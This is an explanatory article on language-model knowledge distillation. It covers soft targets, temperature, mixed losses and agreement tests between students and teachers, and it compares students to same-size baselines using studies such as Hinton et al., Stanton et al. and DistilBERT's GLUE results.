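# Does distilling a large language model preserve its transferable knowledge?

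## What distillation is and what it means for knowledge to transfer

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, called the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, called the teacher. The usual reason for distilling a language model is to reduce cost. A large model needs memory and computation for every word it produces, and Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) note in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that running a model typically costs much more than pretraining it. A smaller model is cheaper to run, answers faster and may fit on a phone.

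Engineers also shrink models by pruning and quantization, which they often combine with distillation. Pruning deletes parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that contribute little to its output. Quantization keeps every parameter but stores each one less precisely, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32. Both methods change the large model itself, whereas distillation trains a separate network, which may have a different design.

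People value a large language model mostly for its breadth. The same model can summarise a court ruling and explain a chemical reaction without special training for either. It is hard to tell from a student's scores alone whether distillation has preserved this breadth, because a small model trained without a teacher also picks up a good deal of general knowledge.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

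A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words (the examples below treat every token as a whole word). Given the text so far, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability it gives, at each position, to the token that really came next. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.80 gives a loss of 0.22 and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. This is the ordinary loss of language modelling, also called cross-entropy or next-token loss. Some models, such as Google's BERT, train on a variant in which they fill in words hidden in the middle of a passage.

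Pretraining text does not need subject labels. Predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook takes some knowledge of chemistry, and predicting the next line of a computer program takes some understanding of what the program does, so a model that gets better at prediction over a broad enough collection of text also picks up facts and skills. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples from one task, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. Because the model starts from its pretrained parameters, it adapts quickly and reaches high accuracy, as *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) describes.

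Very large models can skip even this step. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI researchers tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, without changing those parameters. They gave it each task in plain text with a few demonstrations, whereas a zero-shot test includes no examples from the task. GPT-3 translated, answered questions, unscrambled words and did three-digit arithmetic, although it struggled on some datasets. According to *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, many such abilities appear or strengthen only as models grow, which could make them hard to keep in a small model.

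### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Ordinary pretraining gives a model only the word that came next at each position, while a trained teacher can give it a probability for every possible next word. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", with the next word hidden. BERT assigns high probability to "day" and "life", and small amounts to a long tail of reasonable words such as "future", "story" and "world". Any real passage contains only one of these. Researchers call the teacher's full set of probabilities soft targets when they use it to train another model.

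Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers contain a lot of information about how it generalises. An image classifier will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A student model trained on these small probabilities gets information about which classes resemble each other, which a label alone does not contain.

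The procedure starts with a transfer set, the text on which the student learns to match the teacher. This can be the teacher's own training data or new text, and it needs no labels. Researchers run the frozen teacher over the text and record its probabilities at every position. They then run the student over the same text, measure how far its probabilities are from the teacher's, and adjust the student's parameters to reduce the distance. The probabilities recorded from one pass of the teacher can be used to train many students, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Developers short of storage can keep only the teacher's highest scores at each position.

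The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Take the "beautiful" sentence and pretend that the vocabulary has only three words, with invented scores:

| Next word | Teacher's score | Teacher, temperature 1 | Teacher, temperature 2 | Student |
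|---|---|---|---|---|
| day | 4 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| life | 3 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| story | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The student and teacher (at temperature 1) both rank "day" first, so a test that compared only their top answers would show no difference. But the KL divergence is about 0.04, the sum of three terms of roughly −0.089, 0.142 and −0.012. Nearly all of the discrepancy comes from "life", to which the student gives too little probability.

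Now suppose that the passage in the transfer set continues with "day". The ordinary loss pushes the student's probability for "day" up from 0.80 towards 1 and pushes "life" down towards zero. The distillation loss instead lowers "day" towards 0.71 and raises "life" towards 0.26. With enough text the ordinary loss would give similar probabilities, since other passages with similar openings continue with "life", but the student would need many such passages to estimate the probabilities the teacher provides with one. That is why Hinton and colleagues expected soft targets to let a small model learn from much less data.

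The two temperature columns come from dividing every score by a number *T* before applying the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A higher temperature flattens the distribution. Hinton and colleagues introduced this technique for teachers that are almost always certain. A classifier of handwritten digits may give one particular 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. The difference is informative about that 2, but the probabilities are too small to have much effect on the loss. Raising the temperature makes such differences large enough to learn from. The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher and returns to a temperature of 1 afterwards. Since the training signal shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*T*², researchers multiply the distillation loss by *T*² to compensate. In the example, the student's probabilities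 at temperature 2 become 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, and the divergence falls from 0.041 to 0.014. Multiplying by four brings it to 0.057.

How much it helps to flatten the teacher's probabilities depends on the student and the task. When Hinton and colleagues cut their digit-reading student to 30 units in each of its two layers, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked clearly better than higher or lower ones. Larger students did about equally well at any temperature above 8. For pretraining language models, Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1, which means no flattening. This is likely because next-word probabilities are already spread out, since most sentences can continue in several ways.

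Researchers often combine the two signals in a mixed loss:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{distillation}}$$

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary pretraining, and setting it to 1 leaves only the teacher's signal. In the worked example, if the real next word is "day", the ordinary loss is 0.22 and the distillation loss is 0.04, so α = 0.5 gives 0.13. Studies disagree on the best weight. Busbridge and colleagues trained their students on the teacher's signal alone and found the results statistically similar to those of the best mixture. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tried six values for each teacher and generally found the teacher's signal alone worse than a mixture. In their runs, weak teachers worked best with a low α and strong teachers with a higher one, which makes sense if real text corrects a weak teacher's errors. A failed distillation experiment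 that tried only one value of α is therefore weak evidence against distillation.

### Training on text the teacher wrote

All of this requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush proposed an alternative for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). The teacher translates every sentence in the training set, searching for its most probable complete output, and the student trains on those translations with the ordinary loss, as though people had written them. The survey *KD4MT* (2026) notes that matching probabilities is commonly called "soft" distillation and training on the teacher's sentences "hard" distillation, and that the hard kind amounts to a way of generating extra training data.

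The hard version loses information about the teacher's other likely words. If the teacher completes the example sentence with "day", the student trains on "day" and can't learn from that sentence that "life" had a probability of 0.26. Randomly sampling many completions from the teacher would recover some of this information, since "life" would appear about a quarter of the time, but searching for the single most probable output discards it.

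Many developers cannot choose how to distill a model because they lack access to the teacher's probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) separates white-box distillation, with full access to those probabilities, from black-box distillation, in which developers can only query a closed model such as GPT-5 and collect its text. The same limit applies in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which trains a four-billion-parameter student to carry out tasks on websites. People commonly call both practices "distillation", but a finding about one need not hold for the other.

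Distillation also differs by what the student is for. In single-task distillation, the student learns one job from a teacher that does it well, usually on data from that job. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) examines this setting with a KL loss on the teacher's probabilities. General-purpose distillation takes place during pretraining, on broad text, and is meant to produce a student that others can later fine-tune for their own tasks. Sanh and colleagues made DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this way. Losing all knowledge of chemistry doesn't matter in a student that only sorts film reviews, but it would be a failure in a general-purpose student, so the question of preservation mostly concerns general-purpose students.

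### Transferable knowledge as performance on unfamiliar material

Hinton and colleagues suggested treating a model's knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", that is, as behaviour, rather than identifying it with the model's parameter values. On that view, a student can have its teacher's knowledge without sharing any of its parameters, and we can find out whether it does by testing it.

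Transferable knowledge can then be measured by how well a model performs on out-of-domain material, meaning text or tasks of a different kind from its training text. In-domain material is the same kind of text as the training data, but consists of passages the model has not seen. Lu and Liu, for example, trained every model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They tested in-domain performance on held-out pages from that collection and out-of-domain performance on eleven other collections, which included mathematics problems, program code, court cases, biomedical questions and text in several languages. They also ran fifteen question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

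On running text, the score is usually perplexity, the exponential of the average ordinary loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. One of Lu and Liu's models, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained without a teacher, had a perplexity of 12.2 in-domain and an average of 15.7 out-of-domain. Some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, so this gap does not by itself measure a failure to transfer. Two models' perplexities on the same text can be compared if both models divide the text into the same tokens.

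Web pages about education contain some mathematics, code and law, so "out-of-domain" material is usually rare in the training text rather than absent from it. A test on such material may partly measure how well the student retained the little it saw.

### Against the teacher, and against a model of the same size

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher answers 80% of a set of out-of-domain questions correctly and its student answers 70%. The student keeps 87.5% of the teacher's score, which is useful to somebody who wants to know how much accuracy they would lose by replacing the teacher. Now suppose that a same-size baseline, a third model with the student's architecture and training budget but no teacher, answers 68%. Most of the student's 70% now looks like what any model of its size would have learned from the text, with the teacher adding two percentage points.

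The share of the gap closed puts the three numbers together:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{baseline}}{\text{teacher} - \text{baseline}}$$

Here the share is 2 out of 12, or about 17%. The student has both kept 87.5% of the teacher's score and gained a sixth of the teacher's advantage over the baseline. The formula works unchanged for perplexity. With a baseline at 15, a teacher at 10 and a student at 14, the share is 20%.

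The share is unreliable when the teacher barely outscores the baseline. If the teacher scores 80% and the baseline 79%, a one-point change in the student's score can move the share from 0% to 100%. The share exceeds 100% when the student outperforms the teacher, and it is negative when distillation produces a worse model than ordinary pretraining; Busbridge and colleagues mention examples of both. A better teacher does not guarantee a larger gain, and past some point it can yield a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. The share also depends on a fair baseline. Lu and Liu trained theirs on the same data in the same order and from the same random starting point as the distilled student, with α set to 0, so that only the teacher's signal differed. Where a paper reports only the student and the teacher, readers cannot calculate the share.

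### From model compression to distillation

Cristian Bucila, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published the basic idea of distillation in 2006, calling it model compression. Their teacher was an ensemble, a large group of models that vote on each answer. They passed unlabelled data through it, collected its scores and trained a single small network to reproduce them. Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014) reports that the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

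Ba and Caruana then applied the method to recognising speech sounds. They also trained the same kinds of network without a teacher, so the calculation above can be repeated with their figures. The teacher, an ensemble of nine networks, got 18.5% of the sounds wrong. A student with about 12 million parameters got 21.6% wrong, against 23.1% for a similar network trained on the original labels, so it closed about a third of the gap. With about 180 million parameters, the error rate was 23.6% without the teacher and 20.0% with it, which closed about 70% of the gap. They attributed the remaining gap to a shortage of unlabelled data. They also concluded that a network that reaches a given accuracy by imitation must be big enough for that accuracy, so if it does worse when trained on the original labels, the cause is the training method rather than its size.

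Hinton and colleagues gave distillation its present name, added temperature, and showed that distillation at very high temperatures becomes equivalent to matching the teacher's raw scores, as Ba and Caruana did. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors, a smaller one made 146, and the smaller one trained on soft targets made 74, so distillation closed 91% of the gap between the two networks. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the undistilled network had none of the usual protections against overfitting. Their speech-recognition result is a better guide. The baseline classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, an ensemble of ten such models 61.1%, and the distilled model 60.8%, so distillation closed 86% of the gap. The distilled model's accuracy was 99.5% of the ensemble's, but the baseline's was already 96%. They also cite another group's speech model that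 closed only 28% of the corresponding gap.

These are all in-domain scores, but the paper does contain one small test of knowledge about something absent from the transfer set. Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 before training the student, so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. The student made 206 errors on the test, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of these errors came from a single constant that was too low, which made the student answer "3" too rarely. When the researchers raised it, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the size of the correction using the test results, so the figure is a best case, but the student had plainly learned what a 3 looks like without seeing one. It did much worse when the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s, with an error rate of 47.3%. A similar correction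 reduced that only to 13.2%, compared with 0.74% for the student trained on all ten digits.

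## Theory and agreement tests of whether equal scores mean equal knowledge

A student that scores almost as well as its teacher may still know different things. Suppose both answer 90% of the questions on a test correctly. They agree on the whole test if they miss the same questions and give the same wrong answers, but they disagree on 20% of it if they miss entirely different questions. In general, two models that answer fractions *a* and *b* of a test correctly agree on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of it and at most 1 − |*a* − *b*|. Researchers therefore measure accuracy separately from fidelity, which is how often, or how closely, a student's predictions agree with its teacher's.

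### What the distillation loss leaves unconstrained

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that distillation research relies on an unstated "retention assumption" that a student that matches its teacher on the main score has also kept the abilities that made the teacher reliable.

Developers distill a model by choosing something they can observe in the teacher, such as its final answers or its next-word probabilities, and training the student to match it on a collection of inputs called the transfer set. Let Φ(*M*, *x*) be everything one could observe about a model *M* on an input *x*, including its answer, its confidence, the evidence it relied on and whether it declined to answer. Let *P* be the operation that keeps only the part the student is trained to match. Successful distillation makes *P*Φ(student, *x*) close to *P*Φ(teacher, *x*) for inputs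 like those in the transfer set. But Φ(student, *x*) may still differ substantially from Φ(teacher, *x*) on those inputs, and there is even less reason to expect them to be close on others. Wang calls distillation a "lossy projection" for this reason.

Soft targets narrow the gap, but only on the text in the transfer set.

This logical argument does not establish how often a student that matches its teacher on some inputs differs on others. Training on some inputs usually changes behaviour on others, as when Hinton and colleagues' student recognised 3s without having seen any. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested this more recently in language models, using on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for them. When teacher and student had the same origin, students trained only on mathematics prompts also approached the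 teacher's accuracy in science and code. When the origins differed, students trained on mathematics did substantially worse at code than students trained on code. Distillation in one subject can therefore carry over to others, but testing only mathematics would not show whether it had.

### A linear teacher and student in different domains

*Theoretical Characterization of Generalization in Knowledge Distillation*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyzes when a teacher from one domain helps a student in another. It studies linear models, where the correct output is a weighted sum of the input's features and the model must estimate the weights. The two domains can differ in the kinds of input that occur (covariate shift) or in the true weights (model shift). The paper calculates the student's excess risk, the amount by which its expected error exceeds that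 of the best possible predictor. Even when the domains differ substantially, the distilled student may have a lower excess risk than the same-size baseline under some conditions.

A version with a single weight shows how a teacher from the wrong domain can help. Suppose the student's own noisy examples give an estimate that is right on average, with an expected squared error of *v*. The teacher's weight has an expected squared error of *d*, which includes both the teacher's noise and the difference between the domains. If the student trains on a mixed loss, with squared errors in place of the usual losses, its weight becomes (1 − α) times its own estimate plus α times the teacher's. Provided that the two sources of noise are independent, its expected squared error is

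$$(1-\alpha)^2 v + \alpha^2 d$$

This error is smallest at α = *v*/(*v* + *d*), where it equals *vd*/(*v* + *d*), which is always less than *v*. With *v* = 4 and *d* = 16, the best α is 0.2 and the error falls from 4 to 3.2. The teacher helps despite having four times the student's error because its mistakes are unrelated to the student's. But α = 1 would give an error of 16, and as the domains move further apart, both the best α and the benefit shrink towards zero. So a proof that distillation can help under some conditions does not guarantee that it helps at the setting a developer chooses.

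The same analysis finds a "crossed double descent", in which the student's excess risk can rise and fall with two ratios of weights to training examples, one for the teacher and one for the student. In ordinary double descent, a linear model's error on new data peaks when it has as many weights as training examples, then falls as more weights are added. With few weights, the noise in the examples averages out. At the peak, only one set of weights fits every example exactly, noise included. Beyond it, many sets fit, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest weights overall, which reduces the error. For least squares on independent, standardised inputs, the excess risk below the peak is about σ²γ/(1 − γ), where σ² is the noise variance and γ is the number of weights divided by the number of examples. It equals σ² at γ = 0.5 and 9σ² at γ = 0.9. Adding weights to the teacher can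 therefore hurt the student in one range and help it in another.

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* had already derived the error of linear models trained on the outputs of another model, including a model trained on out-of-domain data. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) gives a reason why gaps in what a teacher can learn may matter less than expected. If the teacher has every feature the student can represent, then the student could not have learned anything that the teacher lacks the features to learn.

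Such results depend on their assumptions. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation*, studied other simplified settings and concluded that distillation speeds up training rather than improving performance on new data. In one setting, approximating a matrix with a much simpler one, they worked out when distillation makes training converge strictly faster.

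### How a student can gain quality and lose range

Linear regression predicts a number, whereas a language model learns a distribution over many possible texts. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, built a toy version of that task from Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clusters of points. The true data came from eight well-separated clusters in a grid, but the student could represent only one. Training the student directly on the data made it compromise among all eight, which put its cluster in the middle of the grid, where there was almost no data.

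The teacher could represent four clusters, each covering roughly two of the real ones, and gave them weights of 0.15, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.33. Cha and Cho then sharpened these weights by raising each to a power β and rescaling them to sum to one. At β = 100, nearly all the teacher's samples came from its heaviest cluster. A student trained on those samples learned that region well but did not learn the rest of the grid.

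They measured the result with two averages:

$$\text{precision} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{student}}[\log p_{\text{true}}(x)], \qquad \text{recall} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{true}}[\log p_{\text{student}}(x)]$$

Precision is high when the student's samples are plausible under the true distribution. Recall is high when the student gives reasonable probability to everything that occurs, so recall here measures coverage, not memory for facts. Distillation raised precision from −20.26 to −0.70 and lowered recall from −2.64 to −42.45.

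Cha and Cho repeated the experiment with language models. They used the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 as the ground truth and generated ten million passages from it. They trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on these passages, generated ten million more from the teacher, and trained 135-million-parameter students on the teacher's text. They trained the baseline student directly on SmolLM2's passages. Lowering the teacher's sampling temperature corresponds to raising β.

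| Text used to train the 135M student | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The "true" model's passages, no teacher | −5.60 | −4.01 |
| Teacher's passages, temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Teacher's passages, temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher's passages, temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher's passages, temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |

At a temperature of 1.0, the student gained a good deal of precision and lost very little recall. Most of the loss of coverage came from making the teacher more selective, which developers often do because it produces cleaner text. Recall matters more than precision for transferable knowledge, because a selective teacher writes less about unusual subjects and its student sees less of them. Precision can also overstate quality, since a model that repeated a few very common phrases would score well on it. Cha and Cho tested only pretraining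 on synthetic text, so it remains open whether precision and recall change in the same way when developers fine-tune a student to follow instructions.

### What toy models can show about transformers

Current language models are transformers, many-layered neural networks that learn their own features from text. Toy models are simpler, but they can show that an effect is possible and identify what controls it, because the researchers know the truth exactly. The linear analysis refutes the claim that a teacher from another domain can never help, and the Gaussian example shows that a student's output can improve while its coverage collapses.

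Linear models can't show how large either effect is in a transformer. They use fixed features and represent a change of domain as a change in weights or inputs. This captures little of the difference between court rulings and program code, which share some vocabulary and reasoning but little else. Training a linear model also reliably finds the best solution, so any difference between student and teacher comes from the data or the student's limited capacity. In neural networks, a difference can also arise because training fails to find a good copy of the teacher.

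### Students that improve without copying

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues demonstrated this failure in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), mainly with image classifiers. They distilled a network into another of identical design, so a perfect copy was possible. The student at first outperformed its teacher, but as they enlarged the transfer set with synthetic images, it agreed with the teacher more often and became less accurate. This makes sense because a perfect copy can't outperform the original. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and so more accurate than the student, closer copying slightly improved the student's accuracy.

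An agreement figure means little without a baseline, because agreement depends partly on how accurate the models are. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of items, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%. For a baseline, they trained students on a different teacher and measured how often those students agreed with the original teacher. The best student of a five-network ensemble agreed with the ensemble on only 86% of test images. Students of unrelated teachers often agreed with it nearly as much, so most of the agreement came from all these models being good at the task.

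The researchers then looked for the cause of the disagreement. Lack of capacity could not explain it when student and teacher had the same architecture, and more or different training images helped only slightly. The main problem was that students did not match the teacher even on the images they were trained on. When a small network was distilled into another of the same architecture, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. But agreement rose to nearly 100% if the student's parameters started at least 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's final ones. A perfect solution therefore existed, but ordinary training found it only when it started nearby. This may partly explain why students with the same origin as their teacher carried so much across subjects in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, since their parameters start much closer to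 the teacher's.

Stanton and colleagues also found low agreement in a small test on film reviews. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, also examined why students can depart from the probabilities they train on and still do better than the teacher. Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, showed formally that if a student's performance drops much less than its teacher's between training data and new data, the student must also have diverged further from the teacher.

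Students that improve without copying their teacher may not be improving because of its knowledge. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) tested this by replacing the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. This uninformative teacher only discourages the student from being too certain. In one experiment with 200-way image classification, an independently trained network was 64.0% accurate, the best distilled student 64.4%, and the best student of the uninformative teacher 65.7%. All of them had the teacher's architecture, so the teacher had almost no advantage to pass on, and the result is a poor guide to learning from a much larger model. The paper reports that its findings also hold for smaller students, but its language tests used only tiny models trained on Shakespeare.

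Distillation from the real teacher did make the student agree with it more. With 90% of the loss coming from the teacher, the two disagreed on 13.6% of images, down from 19.6%. Agreement on the teacher's wrong answers rose by about 12 percentage points, far more than agreement on its correct ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation preferentially transfers errors. Part of the difference probably arises because independent models already agree on most items the teacher gets right, which leaves less room for improvement there. Even so, a student's closer match to its teacher can come largely from copying the teacher's mistakes.

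### The generalisation and fidelity paradox in language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, ran agreement tests on language models of a more realistic size. Their students were Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their teachers had up to 14 billion. They tested mainly on 14 reasoning tasks, six in mathematics and eight in common sense. They also fine-tuned each student model on the same examples without a teacher, so we can calculate the share of the gap that distillation closed. The table gives average accuracy on the six mathematics tasks, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (79.4%) as the teacher and the distillation method that did best on average.

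| Qwen student | Without a teacher | Distilled | Gain in points | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 39% |
| 1.5B | 67.5% | 73.8% | 6.2 | 53% |
| 3B | 71.5% | 76.5% | 5.1 | 64% |
| 7B | 77.8% | 78.0% | 0.2 | 14% |

Ramesh and colleagues report gains of up to 10% on average for small models and about 1.3% for larger ones, and conclude that small models benefit most. This is true in points, but the 3B student closed a larger share of its gap to the teacher than the 0.5B student, which remained 16 points behind. The 7B student had only 1.5 points to gain, so the share it closed is unreliable.

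Ramesh and colleagues call these tests zero-shot because the prompts contained no worked examples. However, the fine-tuning data included questions from all eight common-sense tests and two of the mathematics tests. So the gains mostly show better performance on familiar kinds of question and give little evidence about new subjects.

The paradox in the title concerns fidelity, which Ramesh and colleagues measured in two ways. Agreement is the share of questions on which student and teacher give the same final answer. Reasoning fidelity is the overlap between their written working, scored with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. Distillation generally raised both. With the 14B teacher, the 0.5B student's agreement on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 74% to 85%, and its reasoning fidelity on the GSM8K school mathematics problems rose from 47 to 51. But agreement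 correlated negatively with student performance on MultiArith (−0.63) and another mathematics test (−0.37), and had no significant relationship with it on the other four tests. Reasoning fidelity had no significant correlation with performance on any of the six. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that distillation transfers the ability to do the task but does not always transfer the teacher's way of reasoning.

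The negative correlations are probably weaker evidence than they look. "Performance" here seems to mean the gain from distillation, because the same analysis finds that it falls as students get larger, even though larger students are more accurate. Small students gain the most points but also make the most mistakes that the teacher avoids, which keeps their agreement with the teacher low. Differences in size alone could therefore produce a negative correlation. The overlap score also doesn't reliably track correctness. In one of the researchers' examples, the student reproduced the teacher's steps but wrote 37 where the problem had 33, so it scored high on fidelity and got the answer wrong. In another, the student reached the correct answer by completely different steps from the teacher's.

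The teacher's signal does seem to matter here, unlike in the image experiments with an uninformative teacher. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to the teacher's scores, one student's accuracy in mathematics fell from 55.9% to 5.9%. Moderate noise lowered accuracy by only a few points. Heavy noise gives the student confident wrong targets, which are worse than no information, so this result does not rule out some benefit from a flat signal. They also found that teachers not fine-tuned on the task could reduce a student's performance by up to 40%, while better fine-tuned teachers did not consistently produce larger gains.

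### Wang's proposal and the objections to it

As a remedy, Wang proposes a Distillation Loss Statement, a short passage in which researchers state the student's purpose, the score they use to claim success, and which of the teacher's other abilities matter for that purpose. They would then report how they tried to preserve those abilities, what they tested them on, which losses they found or did not measure, and why they accept the remaining losses. For a student that answers questions from a company's documents, the main score might be the share of correct answers. The statement would also cover whether the student cites the right document and admits when the documents contain no answer.

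One objection is that distillation is meant to be lossy, since a model a tenth of the size can't be expected to keep everything. Wang agrees but replies that researchers should be able to name the losses they expect. Another objection is that some differences between student and teacher are corrections, and the agreement tests partly support this. In experiments by Stanton and colleagues, students with the same design as their teacher were more accurate when they copied it less closely, although closer copying helped slightly when the teacher was a more accurate ensemble. In an image experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues, which also used identical designs, agreement rose most on the teacher's errors. Wang proposes that researchers sort differences into harmful losses, acceptable narrowing, intended corrections and those they have not measured. That is reasonable, but it means that fidelity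 alone can't be the target.

The work that measurement requires is a harder problem. Wang declines to set thresholds, because an error in confidence that is harmless in a toy classifier may be unacceptable in a medical assistant, and so standardises the questions but leaves the answers to the researchers. For low-risk uses, an answer of a line or two would be enough. Where the teacher is a closed model, developers can still sample its answers repeatedly or test what it refuses. This approach keeps the burden small, but it also lets researchers choose which abilities count as important, and they have a strong incentive to choose the ones their student model kept.

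Wang also cites studies that measured losses of robustness and calibration, and includes a checklist of 50 works to support the claim that papers seldom report such losses as standard practice. Wang calls the checklist representative and "not a systematic meta-analysis". Several of the works are about documenting datasets or measuring calibration and do not distill anything. The checklist shows that researchers can already measure many kinds of loss, but not how often distillation papers omit these measurements.

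## Benchmark tests of general-purpose students against their teachers

Developers who release a distilled language model usually publish its scores on public benchmarks alongside its teacher's. The gaps show how much worse the smaller model does on each kind of task, but few releases include scores for a model of the same size trained without distillation.

### DistilBERT

DistilBERT, which Sanh and colleagues released in 2019, was an early and widely used general-purpose student. Its teacher, BERT, has 12 layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and computes a new list of the same length. DistilBERT has six layers of the same design. Because these layers have the same dimensions as BERT's, Sanh and colleagues could initialize them with copies of every second BERT layer instead of random parameters. They then trained DistilBERT on the same text as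 BERT, English Wikipedia and a collection of books.

The training signal was a "triple loss", a weighted sum of three terms. The first is the distillation loss on BERT's soft targets, and the second is BERT's ordinary loss for filling in hidden words. The third, the cosine loss, compares the student's hidden state $h_S$ with the teacher's $h_T$:

$$L_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{h_S \cdot h_T}{\|h_S\|\,\|h_T\|}$$

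This is zero when the two point in the same direction, so it trains the student to copy some of BERT's internal computation as well as its predictions.

DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT but more than half as many parameters (66 million versus 110 million), because it kept all of the roughly 24 million parameters in the table that converts tokens into numbers. It ran about 60% faster than BERT on a server processor, finishing a sentence-comparison test in 410 seconds rather than 668. Training it took only about 90 hours on eight graphics processors.

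The best-known result comes from GLUE, a set of nine tests of English. DistilBERT averaged 77.0 and BERT 79.5, and dividing one by the other gives the claim that the student retains 97% of BERT's performance. The average hides large differences between tasks, as six of the nine show:

| GLUE task | What the model must judge | BERT | DistilBERT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Whether one text implies another (small set) | 69.3 | 59.9 | 9.4 |
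| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 56.3 | 51.3 | 5.0 |
| MNLI | Whether one text implies another (large set) | 86.7 | 82.2 | 4.5 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 89.0 | 86.9 | 2.1 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 92.7 | 91.3 | 1.4 |
| QQP | Whether two questions ask the same thing | 89.6 | 88.5 | 1.1 |

RTE is a two-way choice, so guessing gets about half the answers right. BERT scored about 19 points above that and DistilBERT about 10, so the student kept only about half of BERT's gain over guessing. The test has only 276 questions, so the gap is about 26 answers, and some of that could be luck. But MNLI, which tests the same skill on far more questions, also has one of the larger gaps. On WNLI, the student beat BERT by 56.3 to 53.5, but both scores are close to chance, so this result raised the student's average without showing any ability.

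These scores measure how well a student learns a new task from labels, not zero-shot transfer. Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned the student on labelled examples of every GLUE task, for instance about 2,500 for RTE and 393,000 for MNLI. A large supply of labels can make up for knowledge the student never got from its teacher. The teacher can also help during fine-tuning. On SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, DistilBERT scored 85.8 to BERT's 88.5, but it reached 86.9 when a BERT model already fine-tuned on SQuAD supplied an extra distillation loss.

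Sanh and colleagues also retrained the student several times, changing one ingredient each time, to see which mattered most:

| Change to the training | Effect on the GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Start from random parameters instead of BERT's layers | −3.69 |
| Drop the distillation loss | −2.96 |
| Drop the cosine loss | −1.46 |
| Drop the ordinary language-modelling loss | −0.31 |

Copying BERT's layers mattered more than any of the three losses, so much of what DistilBERT inherited came from BERT's parameters rather than from imitating its predictions. This fits the experiments by Stanton and colleagues, whose image classifiers became near-perfect copies of the teacher only when their initial parameters were fairly close to the teacher's.

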